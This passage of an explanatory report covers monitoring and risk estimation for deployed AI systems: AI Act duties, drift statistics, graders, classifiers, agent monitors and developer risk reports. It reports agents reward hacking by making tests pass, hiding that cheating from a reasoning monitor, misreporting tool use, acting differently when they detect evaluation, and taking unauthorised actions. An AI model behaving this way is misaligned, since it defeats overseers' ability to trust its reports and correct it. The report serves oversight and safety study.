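Epic objected that the researchers had not tuned the model to the hospital, as it expected customers to do. This is a fair point about the threshold, but moving a threshold doesn't improve discrimination. In 2022 Epic released a new version and advised hospitals to train it on their own patients first. Kamran and colleagues (2024) later found a deeper fault in the older version, which had partly been picking up on doctors' existing suspicion of sepsis. Its discrimination was 0.62 on predictions made before patients met the criteria for sepsis, but fell to 0.47, slightly worse than guessing, once they left out predictions made after doctors had begun to act.

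Conditions also change after a system is tested. In April 2020 the same Michigan hospital switched off its sepsis alerts because the pandemic had changed its patient population and the model was raising false alarms (Finlayson et al., 2021).

Providers change their models and servers, sometimes by accident. *A postmortem of three recent issues* (Anthropic, September 2025) describes three overlapping server faults that made Claude's answers worse. One began on 5 August, sending 0.8% of Claude Sonnet 4 requests to servers configured for longer inputs. A routine change on 29 August greatly increased that share, which reached 16% in the worst hour. Another fault occasionally put Thai or Chinese characters into English answers. Anthropic's own tests missed the problem, partly because Claude often recovers from isolated mistakes. Its privacy rules also limited engineers' access to the conversations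 users complained about.

Some changes are deliberate but unauthorised. *Log Probability Tracking of LLM APIs* (Chauvin, Le Merrer and colleagues, 2025) reports three incidents in 2025 in which the version of Grok on the social network X ran with altered instructions. Grok's owner blamed two on rogue employees and one on a bad update.

Finally, a model may behave differently when it detects a test. *Large Language Models Often Know When They Are Being Evaluated* (Needham et al., 2025) tested whether models could distinguish transcripts of tests from transcripts of real use. The best model, Gemini 2.5 Pro, had a discrimination score of 0.83, against 0.92 for people. This ability makes good test results weaker evidence about ordinary use, though it doesn't prove that a model changes its behaviour when tested. Monitoring avoids part of this problem because it examines real tasks, but a model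 might still act differently if it detects the monitor.

### The duties under the AI Act

The AI Act divides monitoring between the provider and the deployer. According to the Future of Life Institute's *Article 12*, a high-risk system's automatic logs must help people identify dangerous situations and substantial modifications. The Act specifies minimum log contents only for systems that identify people remotely from biometric data. Their logs must record when each use began and ended, which database the system searched, the input that produced a match, and who verified the result.

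The AI Act Service Desk's *Article 72* requires the provider to "actively and systematically" collect and analyse data on performance throughout the system's lifetime, so waiting for complaints would not be enough. The provider must also have a written monitoring plan, in proportion to the risks, and analyse how the system interacts with other AI systems where relevant. The original Act called for a binding template for the plan by February 2026, but the 2026 amendment replaced it with guidance, including a template, due by 2 September 2027.

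The AI Act Service Desk's *Article 26* requires a deployer to monitor the system according to the provider's instructions. If the deployer has reason to think that using the system as instructed presents a risk, it must tell the provider and the authority without undue delay and suspend use. It must also keep the logs under its control for at least six months, unless other law, such as data protection law, provides otherwise. This minimum is short for some uses, such as lending, where a lender may not learn for a year or more whether a loan was a mistake.

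It is less clear when Article 72 begins to have a practical effect. Digital Policy Alert, which tracks technology laws, lists it as applying since 2 August 2026 to providers of AI in certain regulated products. This is consistent with the amended text in the Future of Life Institute's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), which postpones three sections of Chapter III, because Article 72 is in Chapter IX. But the postponed sections contain the rules for classifying systems as high-risk, the requirements that providers are supposed to monitor compliance with, and the deployer's duties, so providers have little to check compliance against under Article 72 until December 2027 at the earliest.

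### Six kinds of monitoring

The Act doesn't explain how to monitor, and practitioners say nobody else does either. In March 2026 NIST published *Challenges to the Monitoring of Deployed AI Systems* (NIST AI 800-4), by Rao, Keller and colleagues. The team held three workshops in April and May 2025 with federal staff and about 200 outside experts, and reviewed 87 papers. Two reviewers then sorted the participants' statements into six categories of monitoring and a long list of problems. The table gives a selection.

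| Category | What it measures | Gaps and barriers |
|---|---|---|
| Functionality | Whether the system still works as intended | Detecting drift; few reliable right answers to compare with; no agreed baselines |
| Operations | Whether the service stays consistent across its infrastructure | Logs scattered over many machines; indirect costs |
| Human factors | How people and the system interact | Little insight into who the users are and what they intend; the burden of collecting feedback |
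| Security | Where the system is open to attack and misuse | Detecting deceptive behaviour |
| Compliance | Whether it follows laws, standards and policies | Little tracking of breaches of terms of service; complex rules |
| Large-scale impacts | Wide effects on people | No settled measures of benefit; harms too diffuse for incident reports |

Other problems affect every category. Organisations lack trusted guidelines, can't see inside components that other companies supply, and struggle to hire people who can do the work. Competition discourages them from spending money on oversight or disclosing what they find. One participant said it was "often unclear what exactly to monitor and how".

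Human factors took up a larger share of the workshop participants' statements than of the papers, and security took up a smaller share. Researchers may therefore be neglecting a problem that practitioners meet daily, though the difference could also come from the choice of participants and papers.

Rao and colleagues document opinions but do not measure how common each problem is or how well any method works. Their literature review stops in June 2025. The attendance is also uncertain, because the methods appendix reports over 250 participants but lists workshops of 33, 26 and 157, totalling 216.

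### From a log to an investigation

Monitoring an AI agent, such as one that handles an airline's refunds, begins with a log. Pan and colleagues recommend linking each task to the exact system configuration, the information the agent retrieved, the tools it used, changes to its memory, permission checks, human interventions and effects outside the system. Without a record of the configuration, nobody can later tell whether failures began with an update. CEN and CENELEC's draft logging standard also treats the absence of an expected change as an event. For example, a refund might never reach the customer, or a sepsis tool might not issue an expected alert.

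The airline can't check every request by hand, so it checks a sample. At five minutes each, 100 checks a day occupy one full-time reviewer, and checking every request would take about 100 reviewers. A random sample gives a fair estimate of the failure rate but usually misses rare failures. If one request in 1,000 goes badly wrong, 100 random checks will find such a case on fewer than one day in ten. The airline can also check every refund above, say, €1,000, but it must analyse those cases separately from the random sample because they are not typical.

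The reviewer needs a written definition of failure. Without one, the reviewer may count a refund of the right amount to the wrong card as a success. Some useful signals can be collected without a reviewer. Pan and colleagues suggest tracking how often the system abstains, staff override it, and its tools return errors.

A threshold determines when the measurement triggers an alert. With 100 checks a day and a 5% failure rate, the reviewer expects five failures a day. If the threshold is ten failures, chance alone will trigger an alert on 2.8% of normal days, or about ten times a year. If the failure rate rises to 8%, the same threshold has only a 28% chance of triggering an alert on any given day. A lower threshold would detect the rise sooner but produce more false alarms, and staff who get too many false alarms stop taking alerts seriously.

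The alert has to go to someone with the authority to act on it. Pan and colleagues propose a response that increases with severity, from extra logging to human confirmation and isolation of the system. The investigator first checks whether the failures are real, since a stricter new reviewer can produce the same pattern. The investigator then compares the failures by customer group and software version, and replays some logged requests on the old version. Even if nobody can yet tell which component failed, telemetry can support a quick return to an earlier version.

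### Three things that can drift

Drift is a change over time that alters a system's performance. It can occur in the inputs, the right answers or the system itself, and each kind needs a different check.

**Inputs.** A simple measure of input drift is the population stability index, which comes from credit scoring:

PSI = Σ (qᵢ − pᵢ) × ln(qᵢ / pᵢ)

1. Divide an input into groups, such as age bands or types of admission.
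2. Find each group's share pᵢ in a reference period, when the system was working well.
3. Find its share qᵢ in the current period.
4. Calculate the expression for each group and add up the results. Identical distributions give 0.

Suppose emergency patients rise from 40% to 55% of a hospital's admissions and planned admissions fall from 60% to 45%. The index is 0.15 × ln(0.55/0.40) + (−0.15) × ln(0.45/0.60), or about 0.09. By a common rule of thumb, anything below 0.1 is a minor change. But the index measures changes in the inputs, not in the system's performance. If the tool works much worse for emergency patients, this shift could matter a great deal. Inputs can also change a lot without affecting performance.

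**Right answers.** If the airline makes its refund rules more generous, the same request now has a different right answer. The inputs haven't changed, so measures of input drift won't detect the change, but the failure rate will show it as long as reviewers apply the new rules. Pan and colleagues list falling performance with stable inputs as a sign of drift.

A deployed system can change when its provider retrains the model, compresses it to save money or changes its instructions. *Token-Efficient Change Detection in LLM APIs* (2026) adds other causes, including changes of chip or compiler settings and requests that go to misconfigured servers. Customers who buy through a reseller also have to worry about whether they are getting the model they pay for, and *Is Your LLM Relay Serving What It Claims?* (2026) proposes a low-cost test.

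### Catching a silent change

Providers often offer a fixed version of a model, implying that it won't change. Chauvin and colleagues devised a cheap way to check this from outside. It uses log probabilities, the logarithms of the probabilities that a model assigns to possible next tokens. These fluctuate slightly between identical requests, so a single different value doesn't show that the model has changed.

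1. Send the single letter "x" to the model several times (ten in the main experiments) and request one token of output, together with the log probabilities of the most likely tokens.
2. Do the same in a later period.
3. For each token, calculate the average log probability in each period, a₁ and a₂. The statistic S is the mean of |a₁ − a₂| over all the tokens.
4. Pool the responses from both periods, split them at random into two equal groups, and calculate S again. Repeat this many times.
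5. The share of random splits with an S at least as large as the real one is the p-value. A small value means that chance is an unlikely explanation for the difference.

The team tested the method on 290 slightly altered versions of five small models. It scored 0.92 at distinguishing altered models from unaltered ones, compared with 0.88 for repeating 100 algebra questions and 0.67 for a statistical comparison of longer answers. At GPT-4.1's prices, hourly checks would cost $0.14 a year, compared with $332 for the algebra questions and $146 for the longer answers.

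The researchers then checked 189 commercial endpoints (the addresses through which customers reach a model) every hour for over four months. They found 37 likely changes at seven providers. Endpoints changed about twice a year on average at Fireworks and slightly less than once a year at Chutes.

These results don't show that any provider made its model worse, because a harmless software update can also shift the probabilities. The method is also unavailable to most customers. Only 23% of the endpoints that the team could reach through OpenRouter, a gateway to many providers, returned log probabilities. A deployer who tested hourly at the usual 5% significance level would get around 440 false alarms a year, so frequent checks need a much stricter threshold. A detected change is best treated as a reason to rerun tests on the deployer's own tasks.

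### How many cases it takes to notice a decline

Suppose the refund agent's success rate falls from 95% to 92%, which raises failures by 60%. To compare two periods, the airline needs roughly

n = (1.96 + 0.84)² × [p₁(1 − p₁) + p₂(1 − p₂)] / (p₁ − p₂)²

labelled cases in each, meaning cases for which someone has established whether the agent was right. The 1.96 sets the significance level at 5%, so that the test reports a change only one time in twenty when there is none. The 0.84 sets the power at 80%, so that it detects a real fall of this size four times in five. With p₁ = 0.95 and p₂ = 0.92, n is 7.84 × 0.1211 / 0.0009, or about 1,050. A fall to 90% would take only about 430 cases in each period, but a fall to 94% would take over 8,000.

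At 100 checks a day, the airline would wait 11 days after the fall before it could make the comparison. A sequential test avoids fixing the number of cases in advance. The cumulative sum, or CUSUM, updates a running total after every case:

Cₜ = max(0, Cₜ₋₁ + wₜ)

1. Choose the normal failure rate (5%) and the rate worth detecting (8%).
2. Start the total at zero.
3. After a failure, add ln(0.08/0.05), which is 0.47. After a success, add ln(0.92/0.95), which is −0.032.
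4. If the total falls below zero, reset it to zero.
5. Raise an alert when it exceeds a limit h.

At a failure rate of 5%, the successes outweigh the failures and the total keeps returning to zero, but at 8% it tends to climb. With h = 4, standard approximations give one false alarm in about 8,000 cases, and detecting the fall takes about 400 cases on average. For the refund agent, this means four or five false alarms a year and a delay of about four days. The daily rule of ten failures in 100 would detect the fall about as quickly but produce more than twice as many false alarms.

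CUSUM's advantage over comparing two periods is smaller than the figures of 400 and 1,050 suggest, because it treats the 95% as known, and a deployer needs many earlier cases to establish it. The calculation also assumes that cases are independent. If a cancelled flight brings in 50 nearly identical requests and the agent gets them all wrong, the alert will sound even though the agent's general performance hasn't changed.

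### When nobody knows the right answer

Both methods depend on labels, and getting them is the main obstacle in practice. According to a paper that Rao and colleagues quote, labels are "often delayed, costly, or entirely unavailable". A hospital may need a doctor to read a patient's whole record to decide whether and when sepsis began. If doctors can review five records a day, reviewing 1,050 cases would take seven months, and CUSUM would need about 80 days of reviews. The tool could harm many patients in that time.

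Missing labels can also bias the result. If the sepsis tool raises an alarm, a doctor gives antibiotics early, and the patient never develops sepsis, the record shows a false alarm, even though the tool may have helped prevent the illness. Effective treatment can therefore make the tool look less accurate. One remedy is to have doctors judge a random sample of cases, including some without alarms, without seeing the tool's score.

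Feedback from users is easier to collect but unrepresentative. Workshop participants told NIST that people ignore pop-up surveys or answer only when they are unhappy. A rise in complaints can still prompt an investigation, but the share of complaints does not measure the failure rate.

Checks that need no labels can run before the labels arrive. A hospital can watch for changes in its patient population, missing laboratory values and sudden jumps in the number of alerts. These checks don't show whether the tool is right, but they can help staff decide which records to review first.

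### Fixed tests and model graders

A deployer of a language model can create its own labels by running a fixed set of test tasks every night. The right answers are known and the inputs never change, so a lasting decline in scores suggests a problem with the system, though the deployer has to allow for variation between runs. The tests cannot detect new kinds of customer requests, and they give wrong results once the right answers change. They also have to run on the servers that customers use, because tests on a separate copy would miss faults like the routing error at Anthropic. Anthropic afterwards promised more sensitive tests and continuous testing on its live systems.

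Many deployers use another language model to grade real conversations. It can grade every case, but its errors make a decline in performance look smaller. Suppose the grader catches 80% of failures and wrongly fails 5% of good answers. When the true failure rate is 5%, the measured rate is 0.8 × 5% + 0.05 × 95%, or 8.75%. When the true rate rises to 8%, the measured rate is 11%. The measured rise is 2.25 percentage points instead of 3, and there is more random variation, so the two-period comparison needs about 2,750 cases instead of 1,050.

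This is often worthwhile because grading by a model costs so little. The more serious danger is that the grader's provider updates it, which can change the reported failure rate even when the refund agent stays the same. A deployer should therefore keep the same version of the grader where possible and have people regularly recheck a random sample of its verdicts, including passes, because rechecking only the reported failures won't reveal the ones the grader missed.

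### Watching live traffic

Classifiers are smaller or specialised models that screen requests and answers for misuse in real time. *Constitutional Classifiers* (2025), by Sharma, Tong and colleagues at Anthropic, reported that such filters cut the success rate of 10,000 artificial jailbreak attempts from 86% to 4.4%. The filters increased refusals of real users' requests by 0.38 percentage points and computation by 23.7%. Anthropic's *Constitutional Classifiers++* (2026) described a later version that refused 0.05% of real traffic and took far less computation to run.

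Even a refusal rate of 0.05% means 500 refusals per million requests, and most of the refused requests are presumably harmless because dangerous requests are rare. The detection rate is less certain than the false-alarm rate because Anthropic measured it on artificial attacks rather than real traffic.

A classifier finds only the kinds of misuse its designers anticipated, whereas Clio, a tool that Tamkin and colleagues at Anthropic described in 2024, looks for patterns nobody has specified. A model summarises each conversation, leaving out identifying details, and Clio groups similar summaries. Another model then names each group, and Clio discards groups with too few users. Analysts see the remaining groups, such as "help with job applications", without having to read the conversations. In a test on artificial conversations with known topics, Clio reconstructed the topic distribution with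 94% accuracy.

The minimum group size protects individuals but also hides rare events, since one user planning an attack would not form a group. Tamkin and colleagues call this a trade-off between privacy and granularity, as Rao and colleagues report. Tamkin's team also warns that Clio can't establish what users intend and that patterns among Claude's users may not hold for other systems. Such summaries can therefore help a provider decide what to look for, but they can't replace a search for specific dangers.

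### Reviewing what agents do

An agent can take a forbidden step and still give a correct final answer, so monitors for agents examine the sequence of actions. Pan and colleagues recommend software gates that check every tool call, request for login details and outgoing message. Fixed rules can block clearly forbidden actions, while a second monitor looks for steps that are ordinary on their own but together do not fit the task, such as reading a customer list, compressing it and opening a connection to an unknown server.

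Anthropic published error rates for such a gate in *How we built Claude Code auto mode* (March 2026). The gate is a classifier that reviews actions by Claude Code, Anthropic's programming agent, before they take effect. A quick first check flagged 8.5% of harmless actions, and a slower second check reduced the false-alarm rate to 0.4%. The full process missed 17% of 52 real actions that went beyond what the user wanted. With so few cases, the true miss rate could be anywhere from about 9% to 30%.

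False alarms also build up over a long task. At a false-alarm rate of 0.4% per action, an agent that takes 100 harmless actions has a 33% chance of being interrupted at least once. This makes it tempting to loosen the monitor for long, unattended tasks, where it matters most.

A monitor can detect more misbehaviour if it can read a model's written reasoning. Baker and colleagues at OpenAI (2025) studied a programming agent that sometimes cheated by making tests pass without solving the problem. A monitor that read the agent's reasoning caught 95% of these cases, while one that saw only its actions caught 60%. But when the researchers penalised the agent for reasoning about cheating, it learned to cheat without mentioning it in its reasoning. Developers may therefore have to accept a somewhat less capable or more expensive model to keep its reasoning informative, which the researchers call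 a "monitorability tax".

Detection rates like these don't measure speed. A monitor that identifies every database deletion an hour after it happens has a perfect detection rate but doesn't prevent any of the deletions. When AISI's test agents took unauthorised actions in July 2026, its general security monitoring detected them only after three days. Pan and colleagues would judge a monitor by the severe actions it misses, the burden of its false alarms, the time it takes to detect and contain a problem, and the share of unsafe actions it stops before they have an outside effect.

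### Privacy and cost against coverage

Wider coverage means that a company stores and examines more of what people write, including symptoms that patients describe to chatbots and contracts that employees paste in. Even without names, the times and details in a log can identify someone. Rao and colleagues also point out that a provider may be legally unable to share logs containing personal data without consent, and may have promised business customers not to share their information.

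Privacy rules make faults harder to investigate, as Anthropic found when its engineers couldn't readily examine the conversations where faults occurred. That doesn't justify giving all engineers access to everything. A company can let users submit faulty conversations, give a few investigators access for a recorded purpose, and delete the text after a set period while keeping the counts. If it kept only counts from the start, nobody could reconstruct a failure or correct a grader's mistakes.

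Monitoring can be divided by cost in a similar way. Automatic checks are cheap enough to run on all traffic, while human review is better suited to a random sample and the actions that could do the most harm. A small clinic can't afford even this for every tool it buys. The provider could reach 1,050 labelled cases much sooner by pooling results from many clinics, which is a good reason for Article 72 to place the main duty on the provider. But pooling can hide a failure at a single site, as Epic's customers found, so each clinic still needs a modest sample of its own.

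For models with publicly available parameters, there may be nobody to pool the monitoring data. Anyone can run a copy on their own computers, and the developer receives no logs from these copies and can't withdraw them if it discovers a fault.

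## Estimating risk from monitoring data

Monitoring produces counts, such as 12 wrong refunds in a week or 2,000 flagged conversations in a month. Deciding whether a count is acceptable requires turning it into an estimate of risk, which is the probability of a harm weighted by its severity.

To estimate a failure rate, organisations need to know the exposure, meaning the amount of use in which the harm could have happened. Twelve wrong refunds in 600 tasks is a failure rate of 2%, but in 60,000 tasks it is 0.02%. For self-driving cars, exposure is usually measured in miles driven. For agents, Pan and colleagues suggest task-hours or tool calls. Organisations rarely record these figures, so Pan and colleagues use public incident reports only to classify causes, not to calculate failure rates.

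The exposure should also count only runs in which the incident could have happened. Anthropic reviewed 141,006 evaluation runs and reported three incidents in which its models had entered real organisations' systems, or about two per 100,000 runs. In a follow-up letter, the office of US Representative Casar complained that Anthropic had not fully explained which period, models and types of evaluation those runs covered. These details affect the estimate because a run without internet access could not have led to such an incident. If only a tenth of the runs had access, the rate among those runs was ten times as high.

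Harms are often too rare to count, so operators also record near misses, which are events that could have caused harm but didn't. One near miss occurred when a UK AI Security Institute test agent tried to insert malicious code into an open-source project and the maintainer refused. A leading indicator is a measurement that tends to change before harm occurs, such as how often staff override a refund agent's decisions. Such indicators need careful interpretation, because overrides can fall when the agent improves or when staff stop checking.

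### What an average hides

A failure that happens once in a million uses happens about ten times a day in a service with ten million daily uses. It lowers the average success rate by 0.0001 percentage points, which is too small to show on a dashboard. A reviewer who checks 100 random cases a day would find one about every 27 years.

Multiplying probability by severity doesn't fully solve the problem of comparing frequent minor harms with rare severe ones. Suppose a health chatbot gives the wrong opening hours in one answer in 100, and tells someone with symptoms of a heart attack to wait until morning in one answer in a million. At ten million answers a day, that is 100,000 wasted trips and ten people in danger. A single risk score would require deciding how many wasted trips count as much as one life, and that choice would determine the result. Each level of severity therefore needs its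 own limit. The draft risk management standard from CEN and CENELEC has one process for setting criteria for each residual risk (the risk that remains after the safeguards) and another for the overall residual risk.

### Correcting for the detector's mistakes

Most large counts come from an automatic detector that makes errors in both directions. Its sensitivity is the share of real cases that it flags, and its specificity is the share of harmless cases that it leaves alone. If the true rate is t, the flagged rate is

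flagged rate = t × sensitivity + (1 − t) × (1 − specificity),

because some flags come from real cases and the rest from harmless ones. Solving for t gives

t = (flagged rate + specificity − 1) / (sensitivity + specificity − 1).

Suppose a detector with a sensitivity of 80% and a specificity of 99.9% flags 0.2% of one million conversations. The true rate is then 0.001/0.799, or about 0.125%, so there are about 1,250 real cases. The detector flagged about 1,000 of them and missed 250. The other 1,000 flags, half of the total, are false.

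If the specificity is 99.8%, harmless conversations alone would produce 2,000 flags, so the same count could include no real cases. The estimate therefore depends on knowing the specificity to within a tenth of a percentage point, and few developers know it that precisely. If a test on 10,000 harmless conversations produces ten false flags, the 95% confidence interval for the specificity runs from 99.82% to 99.95%. The rate of real cases could then be anywhere from 0.02% to 0.19%.

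Checking a random sample of the flags by hand works better. If 100 of 200 checked flags are real, then between 43% and 57% of all 2,000 flags probably are. Dividing the estimated number of real flags by the sensitivity gives about 1,080 to 1,420 real cases. This method doesn't require the specificity.

Sensitivity is harder to measure, because only one in 4,000 of the unflagged conversations contains a missed case. Testers usually plant artificial cases and count how many the detector finds. Real cases may be subtler, so the detector may miss more of them than the test suggests. If it finds only 40% of real cases, its 1,000 correct flags mean there were 2,500.

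### Few events, or none

If no grave failure has occurred in n uses, the upper limit on the failure rate is about 3/n, as it is for a vendor's tests. The limit rises to 4.7/n after one failure, 6.3/n after two and 7.8/n after three. Anthropic's three incidents in 141,006 runs therefore give an upper limit of 5.5 per 100,000 runs, more than twice the observed rate.

These limits assume that events are independent. Pan and colleagues warn that failures in field records often cluster. Incidents in badly configured evaluations probably cluster too, since one set-up mistake affects every run that uses it. When events cluster, the true uncertainty is larger than the formula gives.

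Importance sampling makes better use of a small number of checks. Reviewers sample likely failures more often, then weight the results to correct for this. For example, a conversation that was 50 times as likely to be picked as it would be in a uniform random sample gets one fiftieth of the weight.

Sampling conversations by topic gives precise estimates of risk when reviewers already know which topics are dangerous. Suppose 1% of a chatbot's conversations are about doses of medicine. Reviewers check 1,000 of these and find 20 dangerous answers, or 2%, which adds 0.02% to the overall failure rate. If they had checked 1,000 conversations picked at random, they would have had about a one in five chance of finding any of these answers. But if they also check 1,000 of the conversations on other topics and find no dangerous answers, the upper limit on the failure rate for that group is still 0.3%,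 or 15 times the 0.02% from conversations about doses.

### Extrapolating from the riskiest queries

A developer can also learn from queries that have not yet produced a failure. A model that refuses a request 999 times may comply the thousandth time, so every query has some probability of eliciting the harmful output. *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors* (Jones, Tong et al., 2025) used these probabilities to predict a model's behaviour over many more queries than the researchers had tested.

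1. They had a language model write 100,000 queries asking for instructions for each of 19 dangerous chemical and biological substances.
2. From these they drew small evaluation sets of 100 to 1,000 queries and calculated each query's probability p of eliciting a particular harmful sentence.
3. They took the ten highest values in the set and fitted a straight line to the logarithm of −ln p against the logarithm of n, where one query in n is at least that risky.
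4. They extended the line to the number of queries expected in use.

For example, suppose −ln p is 12 for the riskiest query in 100 (p is about 1 in 160,000) and 9 for the riskiest in 1,000 (about 1 in 8,000). Each tenfold increase in queries then multiplies −ln p by 0.75, so it should be 6.75 for the riskiest in 10,000 (about 1 in 850) and 5.06 for the riskiest in 100,000 (about 1 in 160). A test of 1,000 queries that found no failure would therefore have made the system seem safer than it is.

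The straight line comes from extreme value theory, which shows that the largest values in many kinds of data follow one of three types of distribution. Jones and colleagues assume the Gumbel distribution.

The forecasts came within a factor of ten of the true value 72% of the time. Their average error was a factor of about 50, so some must have missed by far more. A simpler method that fitted a curve to all the queries was out by a factor of about 250. It underestimated the risk 72% of the time, compared with 34% for the new method. In a smaller test that looked for useful instructions anywhere in the answer, the average error was a factor of 1.5.

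The method's main assumption is that queries in deployment resemble those in the test, and this fails when attackers adapt to the model. Fitting a line to ten points also makes the forecast sensitive to which queries are sampled. The experiments extrapolated by at most a factor of 1,000, while a popular service handles billions of queries. Jones and colleagues suggest also using the method during deployment, with the highest probability seen so far as a leading indicator.

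### Forecasts checked against real use

Until recently, developers rarely compared their predictions of a model's behaviour with what it did after release. Williams, Sheahan and colleagues (2026) made this comparison for OpenAI's GPT-5 series in *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment*. They took real ChatGPT conversations with an earlier model, removed identifying details, cut each one off after a user's message, and had the new model write the next reply. Another model then graded the replies for 20 kinds of misbehaviour, such as sexual content or lying about the use of a tool. After release, the team graded real conversations with the new model in the same way.

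Over 60 comparisons across three releases, predicted and actual rates had a correlation of 0.91 on a logarithmic scale. The wide range of rates, from about 1 to over 100 per 100,000 replies, makes this correlation less impressive. A forecast that no rate would change would probably also correlate strongly with the actual rates.

On GPT-5.4, Williams and colleagues' simulation method did not beat that simple forecast overall. The simulation was closer for 11 of the 20 categories, including 8 of the 11 whose rates had changed by at least half. Across the three releases, it correctly predicted the direction of changes of that size 84% of the time. Where the comparison was possible, it got 12 of 13 directions right, while OpenAI's usual tests with deliberately difficult prompts got 7. Simulation is therefore most useful when a new model behaves differently from the old one, which is when a developer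 most needs a warning.

The largest error concerned "calculator hacking", in which the model uses its web browser as a calculator while acting as if it had searched. The forecast was 1.7 cases per 100,000 replies, and the actual rate was 35.2, or 21 times as high. The team traces most of its large errors to differences between the simulation and the live service. It estimates that the worst error would have been a factor of about 2.5 without those differences.

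The team registered its first forecasts before the release of GPT-5.4 but revised them six weeks later, after improving the simulation and before looking at the results. It then corrected two mistakes in the comparison figures, both of which had favoured its own method. Disclosing these changes makes the study more credible, but the final comparison is no longer a strict test of a prediction. The data also exclude business customers, programming agents and conversations with attached files.

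The team predicted that no new kind of misbehaviour would occur more than about 3 times per 100,000 replies, and its audit of about 700,000 replies found none. The team assumed that it would notice anything that appeared at least ten times in the audit. At ten million replies a day, a failure just below the predicted limit would still happen almost 300 times daily. Williams and colleagues accept that a catastrophe occurring once in ten million conversations would probably not appear in a simulation of one million.

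### Deciding before the data arrive

An estimate affects what happens only if someone has decided which result calls for which action. An airline might set these triggers for its refund agent:

| Severity | Example | Trigger | Action |
|---|---|---|---|
| Minor | A refund arrives late | More than 2% of tasks in a week | Schedule a repair |
| Serious | The agent charges the wrong amount | More than 0.1% of tasks in a month | A person approves every charge |
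| Grave | The agent reveals another customer's data | One confirmed case | Stop the agent |

The airline also has to decide whether to compare the trigger with its best estimate or with the upper limit. After 1,000 tasks without a wrong charge, the best estimate is zero but the upper limit is 0.3%. If the airline uses the upper limit, a person must approve charges until the agent has completed about 3,000 tasks without a wrong charge. This is safer for a new system, and the extra approval work is temporary.

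A trigger also needs to allow for ordinary variation. Williams and colleagues found that the rate of a typical category of misbehaviour varied more during one model's time in service than between one model and the next. Some of the variation during a model's service came from changes to its instructions. A trigger set just above last month's rate would often go off even though the model hadn't changed.

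People should set triggers before they see the data, because afterwards they can find reasons for the result they wanted. *Mechanizing the User's Eye* (2026) describes a team that did this for a monitor on its own agent. Before reading the trial data, the team decided to switch the monitor on only if it had no recurring pattern of false alarms left to fix, had either found at least one real fault or raised no alarms at all, and added almost no burden on days without faults. The team had previously trusted a check that turned out to test nothing, and had left useful defences in trial mode out of caution. A monitor that can't detect anything could still meet the second condition by raising no alarms, a gap that a test with planted faults would close.

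Software operations teams use a related tool, the error budget. If a service promises that 99.9% of requests will succeed and receives a million requests a month, its monthly budget is 1,000 failures. While some of the budget remains, the team can release new features. When the budget runs out, the team stops releases and works on reliability. The rate of failures also gives an early warning. If 400 failures occur in the first three days of a 30-day month and the rate stays the same, the budget will run out in the middle of day eight.

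Such a budget suits late refunds and failed searches, where the harm is small and nobody expects perfection. It does not suit grave failures, because under a budget of ten leaked patient records a month, the first nine would count as acceptable. For AI systems, the budget should also use corrected counts. Without the correction, false flags in the detector example would use up half the budget.

### Safety cases and Anthropic's risk reports

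When no single rate is enough to judge a system's risk, a developer can write a safety case, a structured argument that the system is safe enough for a stated use. It starts with a main claim, divides it into smaller claims, and gives evidence for each. The airline might claim that its agent can't cause large losses, because software blocks refunds above the ticket price, the agent can't change that software, and staff would notice an unusual number of small refunds. Readers can then challenge each claim separately. If all three claims have to hold and the airline is 95% sure of each, it can be only about 85% sure of the whole argument. Pan and colleagues want a safety case to list the changes that would make it out of date, such as a new model or tool.

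Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy, its rules for managing catastrophic risk, has moved towards this kind of argument. The first version, from 2023, tied required safeguards to levels of capability. GovAI's *Anthropic's RSP v3.0* explains that Anthropic committed to pause if it couldn't put the safeguards in place before reaching the next level. A rewrite in February 2026 introduced regular Risk Reports, which Anthropic (2026) says "quantify risk across all our deployed models".

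The first report argued that the risk of catastrophe from Claude Opus 4.6 or a less capable Anthropic model automating research and development was very low. METR's *Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section in the Anthropic Risk Report* concluded that the report did not adequately support this claim. METR was judging the argument, so the risk could still be very low.

The August 2026 report contains measurements and judgements. The figures and ratings in the table come from The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off*, Mowshowitz's *Anthropic Risk Report*, Benzinga's *Anthropic Raises AI Risk Concerns* (2026) and Axios' *Anthropic sees AI risks rising, no plan to release stronger "Model 2"* (2026).

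| What Anthropic reports | Basis |
|---|---|
| Contractors had 133 million chats with the bioweapon filters off | A count of exposure |
| An unreleased model, "Model 2", scored 62.8% on a test of substituting for Anthropic's researchers, compared with 50.3% for Mythos 5 | A measured score, though its meaning for real research is a judgement |
| AI makes Anthropic's research significantly faster, but not twice as fast | Judgement |
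| Its models may give significant help to people seeking novel weapons, but can't substitute for scarce experts | Judgement |
| The risk of misalignment in high-stakes settings has risen from "very low" to "low" | Judgement, prompted by recent cybersecurity incidents |

The count of 133 million does not show how many chats were dangerous. Even a rate of one in a million would mean 133 dangerous chats. The ratings at the bottom of the table matter most for decisions, but none is a measured rate. Anthropic acknowledged in February that ruling out one of its research thresholds for Claude Opus 4.6 required assessments "more subjective than we would like".

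Applying a numerical threshold still requires judgement. Anthropic's threshold for automated research is AI that compresses two years of progress at the 2018–2024 pace into one. There is no direct measure of progress, so someone has to choose an index and decide how much of the acceleration is due to AI. METR's November finding that Anthropic was improving its models about twice as fast as a year earlier doesn't establish whether the threshold has been met, because it uses a different baseline.

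Anthropic also changed a threshold while its models were approaching it. Until May 2026, the threshold for novel weapons covered AI that could "significantly help" people seeking to make them. It now covers AI that can "functionally substitute" for scarce human expertise. Anthropic says the new wording better matches the danger it is concerned about, which may be true. But in its August report, Anthropic accepts that its models may provide significant uplift, so they would arguably have crossed the old threshold. A developer that rewrites a threshold should report its models against both versions for a while, so that readers can see whether the risk or the definition has changed.

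An outside review is the obvious way to check estimates that rely so heavily on judgement. Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust, which helps oversee the company, has been able to request one since April 2026. According to The Next Web, it had not done so for the August report.

### Risks without precedent

Some people object that nobody can quantify the risk of something that has never happened. No AI system has yet caused a catastrophe on the scale these reports consider, so there is no frequency to measure, and a figure such as "1% a year" would only make an opinion look precise.

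A record of safe use gives only limited assurance about catastrophic risk. After a billion uses without a catastrophe, the 95% upper confidence limit on the catastrophe rate is about three per billion uses. At ten million uses a day, that rate would mean about 11 catastrophes a year. The record also comes from earlier models, and a new model may be able to do things they couldn't.

The usual reply is that thresholds on capabilities and other indicators can substitute for the missing probability. Testers can check whether a model breaks into a realistic simulated network, even though they can't measure the chance that it will help someone shut down a power grid next year. OpenAI restricted GPT-6 Astra's cyber skills because the model had reached a predefined capability level, without needing to estimate how many attacks would otherwise follow.

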